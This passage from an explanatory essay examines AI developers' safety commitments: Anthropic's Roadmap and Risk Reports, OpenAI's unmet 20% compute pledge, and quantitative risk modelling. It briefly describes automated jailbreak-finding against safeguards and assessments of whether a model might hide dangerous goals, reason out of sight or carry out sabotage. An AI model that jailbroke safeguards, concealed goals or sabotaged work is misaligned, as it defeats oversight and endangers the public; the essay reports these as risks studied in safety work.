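The goal on outside testers was harder, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in reaching it. The company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It built an automated system to find them too, and compared its results with the outsiders' on eight questions and three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. By Anthropic's account, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had taken weeks to months. Anthropic met this goal almost three months early.

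Anthropic delayed or scaled back other goals. On 5 May, it postponed the first phase of the secure mock-up from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for general security improvements. It later judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project, although it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original plan.

The date for the alignment goal passed on 1 October, and Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It had kept its constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave, up to date. It had also made interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, an important part of its assessments. But it had tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended, and had stopped routinely comparing samples of training data with the constitution because the comparison found nothing that existing reviews had missed.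 That may be a good reason to stop the comparisons, but Anthropic didn't replace the goal, so the October Roadmap had no dated goal for alignment.

Anthropic added two policy goals on the same day. By 15 December 2026, it will publish a proposal on independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. By 15 January 2027, it will either publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

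These dates matter because Anthropic expected to accomplish most of its goals by the time its AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. In the October update, central records of AI development and automated attack investigations were both unfinished. Three weeks later, Anthropic declared that its AI had met that capability threshold. As early as version 3.0, Mowshowitz objected that even the full list would omit the main danger of automated research, which is that models could improve faster than anyone can check them. The policy goal for January 2027 addresses that danger, but only with a proposal.

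### Goals as a forcing function

Anthropic describes the Roadmap as a "forcing function", meaning something that makes a company do work it would otherwise put off. Safety work is often easy to put off. For example, moving research onto isolated computers makes model weights harder to steal, but it slows down the people building the next model and needs help from other departments, whose managers can reasonably decide that something else is more urgent. Once the company has published a date, the project lead can tell those managers that a delay will embarrass everyone, and the chief executive has a reason to support the project lead.

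As evidence, Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build its ASL-3 protections, which were activated in May 2025. Anthropic's announcement of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the old policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar policies within months.

But Anthropic was under more pressure to finish the ASL-3 safeguards than it is to meet its Roadmap goals. Its policy barred it from releasing a model above the relevant threshold without those safeguards, so a delay in the safety work could have delayed a product. If it misses a Roadmap goal, it can still release the product. The ASL-3 case is good evidence that a company will find staff for safeguards its next launch depends on, but much weaker evidence that it will do so just because it has published a date.

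The Roadmap's record is mixed on this point. Publishing a date for the secure mock-up didn't lead Anthropic to commit enough resources to keep it on schedule alongside the general security work. Also in May, Anthropic decided not to set a further goal on data retention because it thought other internal processes would move the work along well enough. Anthropic finished the automated jailbreak system early, which supports the case for public goals, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have built the system just as quickly without one.

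Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. Outsiders can partly check this, because the archive keeps each goal's old wording and date and the reason for the change. An ordinary company can use the same safeguard against directors who loosen a target they are about to miss. The safeguard worked for the mock-up, since anyone can read that Anthropic postponed the work, citing general security, and decide whether that reason was good enough.

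### Risk Reports

Readers can't tell from a list of finished projects how dangerous the models still are. Anthropic addresses this in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus any internal model the company has found to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

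Under Anthropic's rules, staff first describe how each threat could lead to a catastrophe. They then set out the evidence on what the models can do and how they tend to behave, followed by the safeguards and how well these work. From this they assess the "remaining absolute risk", which is all of the risk that remains, not just the marginal risk. They then explain whether the benefits justify this risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

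Anthropic can still use competitors' models as a reason to go ahead. If it does so when industry-wide risk is high, it has to explain the comparison, and if the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. This is more transparent than Google's approach to competitors.

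In its first report, from February 2026, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage that led to a catastrophe. Mowshowitz quotes its assessment of the risk as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic argued that models trained like Opus 4.6 were unlikely to have dangerous goals, that its tests had found no sign of such goals, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them, and that the model had limited ability to reason out of sight or act alone. Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but thought it rested mainly on the last two claims. Both depend on the model being fairly weak, so the argument will stop working as models improve.

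Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the question into eight claims, including "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". Anthropic also considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. If they do, it thinks other factors, such as its safeguards, are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Two readers could accept this wording and still disagree about the risk. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that such a misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 70% chance that something would prevent a catastrophe, then there is a 0.3% chance that the misalignment exists and nothing would prevent a catastrophe. If the two phrases mean 5% and 55%, the chance is 2.25%, more than seven times as high. Anthropic announced in February that the reports would "quantify risk", but a board couldn't calculate how much work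 remained from a rating of "low".

### Reported risk and targeted work

Both documents have clear parallels in enterprise risk management.

| Enterprise term | Closest equivalent at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Test results on what each model can do |
| Residual risk | Remaining absolute risk in the Risk Reports, described in words |
| Risk treatment | Roadmap goals, with dates but no published owners or budgets |
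| Key control indicator | Results such as the automated system's record against human testers |
| Risk tolerance | None fixed; executives weigh risks against benefits each time |
| Target risk | None fixed; the industry-wide recommendations come closest |

Anthropic therefore reports its residual risk and sets targets for its work, but it hasn't decided what level of risk the work should achieve. Its recommendations for the industry could serve as a rough target, and staff have to discuss in each Risk Report whether the company meets them, which amounts to reporting a gap. But Anthropic hasn't committed to closing that gap, so it doesn't determine how much the company spends. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could at least have promised minimum staffing or investment for its goals.

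The company expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for known types of chemical and biological weapon and for misaligned models, though it won't guarantee this. It states no such expectation for novel weapons or automated research, the two threats for which it thinks developers would probably need the most protection, with security near RAND's level 4.

Anthropic chooses goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable", which makes the Roadmap closer to a forecast than a target. If the achievable work would cut the annual chance of weight theft from 4% to 2%, but the directors would like 0.5%, the company could meet every goal on time and still have four times the risk they want. Even the success with jailbreaks has this limitation, because Anthropic showed that it has a faster way to find holes in its filters but could meet the goal however many holes the system found.

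Goals for safety work have the advantage that people can check them. On 1 January 2027, Anthropic's directors can find out whether the company has central records of its AI development. They would find it much harder to tell whether the annual risk of a catastrophe had fallen from 0.4% to 0.3%.

Anthropic, like Google, could still publish the level of risk it considers right. The collective action problem is a reason not to promise a pause, but it doesn't prevent a company from stating what it is aiming for.

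### What the pause commitment was worth

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause. They argue that the old commitment made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious and might have led others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is too high and defends the release anyway. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting the reports.

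Williams and Freund viewed the change more favorably when they considered how firm the old commitment had been. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. They preferred that Anthropic openly retreat from the commitment rather than keep it and avoid a pause by arguing that its models added little risk. Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue this even when it wasn't true.

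That is a fair defence of the new policy, but it doesn't excuse how Anthropic presented the old one. Williams and Freund say that many people took the commitment as binding and that the company failed to correct them. Mowshowitz writes that people relied on the promise when making important decisions.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models at the automated research threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Mowshowitz points out that neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards. Anthropic says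 only that it would strongly consider a pause in that case.

Mowshowitz also fears that without a firm commitment, Anthropic won't maintain the practical ability to stop. The company has at least shown that it can slow down without such a commitment. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it postponed its next model's training from November 2026 to January.

If only common rules can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning hard for them. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought its efforts fell short of what its own argument required. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation. Mathur reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. A month earlier, critics were attacking a draft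 bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who argued that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. The November principles are much closer to what the collective action argument requires, if Anthropic supports them in actual bills.

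### Who marks the work

Anthropic sets its own goals, decides whether it has met them and chooses what to leave out of the public reports. Williams and Freund compare this to a student grading their own homework. Mowshowitz is more worried about the "strong argument" standard, because a company can always persuade itself that its argument is strong when it badly wants to release a model. Under the old safety levels, Anthropic had to do specific things or admit that it hadn't. He would trust the new standard even less at companies such as xAI and Meta.

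Anthropic replies that lists of required controls for future models turned out to be too rigid. It agrees that third parties would be the best judges of whether a developer's argument is good enough, but says that no well-established organisations yet do such reviews. Mowshowitz describes Karnofsky's view that it helps if a Risk Report can't block a release, because the writers then have less reason to play down the danger. Mowshowitz accepts that this makes reports more honest, but it also means that an alarming report has no automatic effect.

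Outside reviewers could be even more candid, because they don't depend on the product launching. Anthropic has to commission a full external review only when a report covers a model at the automated research threshold and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings.

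At least one section of the August report received a demanding review, for which Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the models' capabilities, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

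Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details would have shown competitors how to speed up.

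METR was willing to contradict Anthropic in public, so Anthropic is no longer the only judge of its own work. But without knowing what level of risk Anthropic was aiming for, METR can judge only whether "low" is an accurate description of the risk, not whether the risk is low enough.

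## The case for promising compute, staff and budgets directly

Some researchers want developers to promise specific resources for reducing risk, because an outside reviewer can count people and chips even when they can't tell whether the risk is low enough. A company could commit 50 security engineers or a tenth of its computing power without first estimating the chance of a catastrophe. An auditor could check the promise against the payroll and the logs of which team used which chips. Computing power, or compute, matters most because it makes up most of AI companies' expenses, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

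An auditor can also check such a promise quickly. The company in the data breach example would know within months whether it had hired the analysts, but it could go three years without a breach and still learn little about whether its plan had worked. Developers can also predict more easily what they will give up. One that promises a tenth of its compute knows the size of its commitment, whereas one that promises to pause can't know how long the pause will last or how far ahead its competitors will get. Anthropic's collective action argument is therefore much weaker against a promise of resources than against a promise to pause.

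### What people have asked developers to promise

Williams and Freund suggested minimum staffing or investment for Anthropic's Roadmap goals. They thought this would be "relatively low-cost" and make the company more accountable, but they didn't propose an amount. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed one security project to free resources for others. If it had promised minimum staffing, it might have had to break or revise that promise.

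In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to funding for capabilities, although a company that spent the other two-thirds on capabilities would still spend twice as much on them. Many kinds of work would count, including methods for testing whether models tend to use their dangerous abilities, and tools to defend against influence operations, biological threats and cyberattacks. A company that sells cyber defence could probably count some of its ordinary product development.

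The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul have already promised resources but did not say how much. In the text (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), they promise to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to their other commitments and to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks. "Sufficient" presumably means enough to keep risks below each company's own thresholds, so if a company's thresholds are vague, nobody can show that it has spent too little.

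The signatories also promised to be open with the public about how they carry out these commitments, including the clause on resources. They can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but should still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments. On a literal reading, every signatory should already be telling someone what resources it has assigned.

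A more recent proposal ties the amount to how capable models are. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants developers to give safety 25% of compute by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a rising share after that. The index combines results from many benchmarks, and ptd gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 169.

The 25% comes from nuclear plants, where ptd says safety often takes 20–30% of capital costs. The score of 205 comes from comparing the worst nuclear accident, which ptd estimates did $700 billion in damage, with the worst AI attack, at $3–6 billion. The accident did roughly 120 to 230 times as much damage, or about seven to eight doublings. If every five points on the index doubles the danger, a model capable of nuclear-scale damage would score between 203 and 208. ptd admits that the doubling assumption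 is heavily simplified. It is also hard to see why the right share for a reactor would be right for an AI company.

The design of this compute commitment is better than its specific numbers. A share of compute that rises with model capability doesn't have to be renegotiated for each new model, and an advance trigger gives a company time to hire people who can use the compute well.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

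OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind on 5 July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The company wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It called the new team its chief bet in basic research, but expected "many teams to contribute".

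The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount, according to about six people familiar with its work. Its compute came from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

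Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment. Five sources said the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned, while another said the team had struggled from the start. But Leike had written under his own name that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", so the basic account doesn't depend only on anonymous sources.

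The sources also thought that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. A well-written promise should make such influence less important, because a team leader can point to the amount the company promised for the quarter. OpenAI's promise set no quarterly amount, and one source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year.

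That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to provide the 20% or, if it didn't plan to, what percentage safety research was getting, in the *Letter to OpenAI* published by Senator Brian Schatz's office. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold its promise, which BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) describes as 20% for "safety-related research over multiple years". Altman wrote the next day that the compute was for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*.

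OpenAI did mention many teams in 2023, but it promised the compute for one problem, aligning superintelligence. It described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of products such as ChatGPT. The broader promise, for "safety efforts across the entire company", could include all of that existing work, so OpenAI could have met much of it without starting anything new.

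The four-year period of OpenAI's compute promise ends in July 2027. Since OpenAI never published a schedule, it could deliver most of the compute in the final months and still keep the promise as worded. Outsiders therefore can't yet show that OpenAI has broken it, even though the team announced with the promise was disbanded in 2024.

### A fifth of what?

The words "secured to date" make OpenAI's promise much smaller than it sounds. The South China Morning Post reported that the company was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include chips that OpenAI hadn't bought yet. Altman's 2024 post also left out that limit, although the company's letter to the senators kept it.

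Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800. The table shows what share of each year's compute would go to safety under four readings of the promise.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
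| 20 units in all, 5 a year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 20 units in all, 17 of them in year 4 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

If a company promises a fixed amount of compute equal to a share *s* of its current total, and that total grows by a factor *g* each year, the promised amount will be a share *s* ÷ *gᵗ* of the total after *t* years. For example, if a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and promises 20, those 20 units would be only 0.7% of the fourth year's total if compute tripled each year. If compute doubled each year instead, a fifth of each year's total would add up to 300 units over the four years, 15 times as many as a promise of 20 units for the whole period.

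A company can avoid this by promising a share of something that grows with it. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholder approval, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Its board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The pledge is for public benefit generally, including a focus on the labour market, and doesn't commit anything to safety research. But the fund will grow with the company, and a compute promise could work the same way.

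### What developers disclose

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gives figures on the company's use of compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety work. This is a share of research compute, so it presumably excludes the chips that serve customers.

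Journalists disagree about what a second figure, 12%, refers to. Mint and The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* say it is safety's share of the research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says it is the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of any kind. The EconoTimes reading seems more likely, because Anthropic had discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents and would need such a measure to do so. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 6–12% as going to "safety monitoring", which is much narrower than safety work. A promise stated in the same terms would be hard to enforce if careful readers can't agree on what a company's published numbers mean.

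A single week is also a small sample. Anthropic reported the 6% figure but didn't promise to maintain it, so it could halve that share without breaking a promise. But Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such measurements, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. That would make a future promise much easier to audit.

OpenAI's stronger monitoring in 2026 needed about 20% extra computing, which could easily be confused with the 20% it promised in 2023. The extra computing was for the ongoing supervision of today's models, whereas the earlier promise was for research on controlling future ones.

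Neither company's figure covers safety staff or money. Staff are hard to count even with full access to the payroll, because many researchers work on safety only part of the time. According to Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI folded its Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm. Someone there who splits the week between alignment and improving models' coding could count as one safety researcher, half of one or none.

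Headcount will also matter less as AI does more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as the capital share of AI research spending, roughly the part spent on things like chips rather than people. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. A promise to employ 100 safety researchers would mean little if the capability teams ran nearly all of those agents.

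The voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September doesn't appear to set a minimum either. The National lists the accord's steps as internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee. The auditor could check a spending promise only if a company had made one.

### How a developer could meet the number without reducing risk

The label "safety" can cover very different amounts of work. Suppose a developer with 100 units of research compute uses 6 on work that only makes models safer, 74 on work that only makes them more capable, and 20 on work that does both equally. Training a model to follow instructions reliably might belong in the mixed group, since it prevents some harmful behaviour and makes the product easier to sell. The safety share is 6% if the developer counts mixed work as capability and 26% if it counts it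 as safety. Under the looser rule, the developer could promise ptd's 25% without changing how it uses its compute.

Anthropic used the stricter rule for its 6%, according to The Indian Express. This rule is the better basis for a promise because it leaves less room to relabel other work as safety research. But it could discourage safety research that also improves the product, so a developer might report that research separately.

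The effect of a promise also depends on where the compute comes from. The same developer could reach 25% under the strict rule by moving 19 units out of its other research, which would slow its progress on capabilities. Or it could buy 25 more units and give them all to safety. It would then be using 31 of 125 units for safety, also about 25%, without slowing its other research. Someone who wants the promise to slow AI development should therefore ask for a limit on capability research as well.

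A company can also waste the resources it promises. If it is behind on its promised share of compute near the end of the year, it can catch up most quickly by running large, unnecessary tests on idle chips. A promise that covers only compute also favours research that uses a lot of it, even though work such as investigating insider threats mostly needs people.

Even honest, useful spending doesn't show that risk is low. Two developers might each spend 10% of their research compute on safety, while one's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and the other's stop 90%. Both would pass an audit of their spending, but a third developer that stopped 99.9% with less compute could fail it.

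### A minimum with a measure of results beside it

Supporters of spending promises can accept most of this and reply that the promise is only a minimum. A developer would also publish a target for results, such as the share of simulated attacks its safeguards should stop. If it spends the promised amount and misses the target, its directors learn that it spent too little or that staff chose the wrong work. If it meets the target with resources to spare, it can move them to a weaker safeguard or publicly lower the minimum.

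When research takes years, measuring results can't replace a promise of resources. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve superintelligence alignment, and no test after six months could have shown whether it was on course. Checking the team's compute would have revealed a problem within one quarter. Resource promises are therefore most useful for long-term research, while developers can judge filters and security more directly by how well they work.

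The amount still needs a justification. Bengio and his co-authors compared their proposed third with spending on capabilities, ptd took the figure of a quarter from nuclear plants, and OpenAI didn't explain why it chose a fifth. The company in the data breach example calculated its $0.9 million by adding up the cost of the controls that would meet its target. An AI developer can't link spending to risk as precisely, but it can estimate the staff, hardware and lost research time needed for a specific goal, such as protecting model weights from a foreign government, and promise at least that much. Minimums for individual goals, as Williams and Freund suggest, are easier to defend than a round percentage of compute.

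## Whether frontier AI risk can be measured well enough to track against a target

A developer that ties its safety spending to a risk needs to know whether the money is reducing that risk. The measurement it needs depends on what it promised. To check a limit of 1% a year, its analysts have to estimate the level of risk. To check a promise to halve the risk by December, they have to detect a change, which they can sometimes do without knowing the level. To check a promise to catch nine out of ten simulated attacks, they only have to measure the share caught, which is a proxy for the risk.

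### Why counting disasters doesn't work

The payments company can estimate its fraud losses by counting, because it has ten frauds a year. A developer can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, but a clean record still contains some information. If the chance of a disaster is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of *n* clean years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make such a record less than 5% likely, which leaves an upper limit of about 3 ÷ *n*:

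*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

An engineer would need about 30,000 years of comparable operation without core damage to show that a reactor's rate of core damage is below the American limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. A hundred identical reactors would take three centuries to provide them. In aviation, counting accidents can verify the overall rate of fatal accidents from aircraft systems, but not the rate of each type of failure. Showing that the overall rate is below one in 10 million flight hours takes 30 million hours without such an accident, which 10,000 planes each flying 3,000 hours a year would complete in one year. The same fleet would need a century to show that one type of failure happens less than once in a billion hours.

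Frontier AI safety frameworks have existed for about three years. By the exact version of the formula, three years without a catastrophe would be consistent with an annual chance of one as high as 63%. Confirming that the annual chance is no more than 1% would take 300 years without a catastrophe, or 60 if five similar developers pooled their records. The years also have to be comparable. A reactor changes little from one year to the next, whereas a developer replaces its best model with a more capable one every few months, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2025 is mostly evidence about that year's models.

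Counting events is also a slow way to detect a change in their rate. To have roughly an 80% chance of confirming that a control has halved the rate, an analyst needs about 50 events from before the control and 25 from after it. The payments company would need five years of records from before the control and another five from after it. A developer whose risk fell from 1% a year to 0.5% would need 5,000 years of records for each period.

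The same formula is much more useful for proxies, because a developer can run as many trials as it likes. If a filter blocks all of 3,000 dangerous requests, the team can be 95% confident that it lets through fewer than about 1 in 1,000 requests of that kind. Small samples still give imprecise estimates. A security team that catches nine out of ten simulated attacks could have a true success rate anywhere from 56% to 99.7%, while catching 90 out of 100 narrows the range to 82–95%. The trials also have to be independent and realistic. If the 3,000 requests are all rewordings of one trick, the team learns little about whether the filter blocks other tricks.

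### Multiplying the parts of a scenario

Analysts who can't count a harm can divide it into parts they know something about, and multiply them:

*expected harm per year = attempts × uplift × chance of success × harm per success*

Uplift is the factor by which a model's help improves attackers' results. In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 200 times a year. Without AI, 2% of attempts would succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model makes success 1.5 times as likely, the expected harm rises to $30 million a year, and the model is responsible for the additional $10 million.

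The errors multiply too. Even if the analysts knew the uplift exactly, they might only be able to give ranges for the other three factors, such as 63 to 632 attempts a year. Say that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and that its top is ten times its bottom. If the errors are independent and lognormal (the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve), the top of the range for the total is 54 times its bottom:

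*10^√3 ≈ 54*

The expected harm is then somewhere between about $4 million and $220 million a year, so the top of the range is about 54 times the bottom. A fourth factor this uncertain would increase that ratio to 100. Multiplying the three ranges directly would give a ratio of 1,000, but an overestimate of one factor will often offset an underestimate of another. The errors don't offset each other if they have a common cause. For example, an expert who overrates criminals may overestimate how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

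If an estimate ranges from $4 million to $220 million, nobody can tell whether the company has met a target of $20 million. To be 95% sure of staying within a limit, the developer would need a central estimate about 7.3 times lower than the limit, or 0.14% for a limit of 1%. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey by 29 researchers, the European Union's code of practice calls for a safety margin to account for such uncertainty, but developers often leave it out.

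Relative changes are easier to detect. If a new control halves the chance of success, the expected harm also halves, to between $2 million and $110 million. The level is still uncertain, but the uncertain factors are the same before and after, so they cancel out of the comparison. A developer could therefore track a target of halving this risk even though it couldn't track a target of $20 million.

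This only works if the other factors stay the same. If attackers respond to the control by trying twice as often, the harm doesn't fall. The control may also affect only part of the risk. If the theft of model weights accounts for somewhere between 20% and 80% of the danger from a model, halving the chance of theft reduces the danger by between 10% and 40%. A relative target also doesn't establish when the developer should stop, because its directors can't decide how many halvings to fund without some idea of whether the risk started at 10% or 0.01%.

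### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI, which proposed deriving safeguards from a numerical limit, have tried this method on cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models, built with help from outside security experts, of scenarios ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates an expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

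The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, based on case studies and reports about criminal groups. They calculated an attack's chance of success from its steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Every step has to succeed, so small improvements at each step compound. An attack with five steps that each have an 80% chance of success works 33% of the time. If AI raises each step's chance to 90%, the attack works 59% of the time.

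They then connected the factors to two tests of AI models. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each test. For each task, they asked experts to estimate how many attackers there would be, and how often they would succeed, if an AI could solve every task up to that one. An analyst can use the answers to look up a model's estimated risk from its test results.

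Of the 43 security experts the team approached, nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert faced up to 50 questions. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their answers in an online workshop, then estimated everything again. This process can take weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

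To combine the estimates, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. It repeated this many times to build a distribution of possible losses. Because each draw used only one expert, a pessimist's high estimates stayed together, and the result didn't depend on treating the errors in those estimates as independent.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected loss, proportionally most for phishing by amateurs. In the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. The decrease in these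 two scenarios may therefore come from the method rather than from AI.

The risk models estimate something closer to inherent risk than to residual risk, because they assume that attackers can use an AI without safeguards. Murray and colleagues write that another factor could represent an attacker's chance of getting such access, but they left it out because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards on most AI models. That chance is the most useful factor for a developer tracking its own progress, since it is the one the developer controls and can test. If stronger safeguards cut it from 80% to 20%, the expected loss in the risk model would fall by three-quarters, whatever the other factors were.

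Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts can see where they disagree. Two people who disagree about whether a risk is "high" may not know why, but if one expects 50 criminal groups and the other expects 500, they can look for evidence about the number of groups.

### How far the experts disagreed

The nine experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage), partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable, so the estimates are least reliable for future models, which a developer would most like to plan for.

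Experts' ranges were an uneven guide to how wrong they might be. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the figure for attackers without AI and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

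The simulated experts matched the humans closely on probabilities, with an average difference of less than 6%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities were 70% too low, the true expected loss would be 37 times the estimate. In the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'. Eight of the nine models use only simulated experts, and Murray and colleagues accept that the models' loss estimates may be systematically too low.

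*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study using a similar approach, notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. The study argues that early models of AI risk have to rely heavily on such judgement because some of the dangers, such as losing control of an AI, have no precedent. But AI experts lack the failure records that nuclear engineers have, so if they share a mistaken assumption, they may agree with one another and all be wrong.

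Ziosi and colleagues consider the proper use of expert judgement for frontier AI underexplored. They warn that numerical estimates can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, especially when managers use them to compare dangers or allocate resources. A developer that uses risk targets to set budgets would be doing both, so it should give its directors the full range of estimates instead of a single figure.

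### A trial in a biology laboratory

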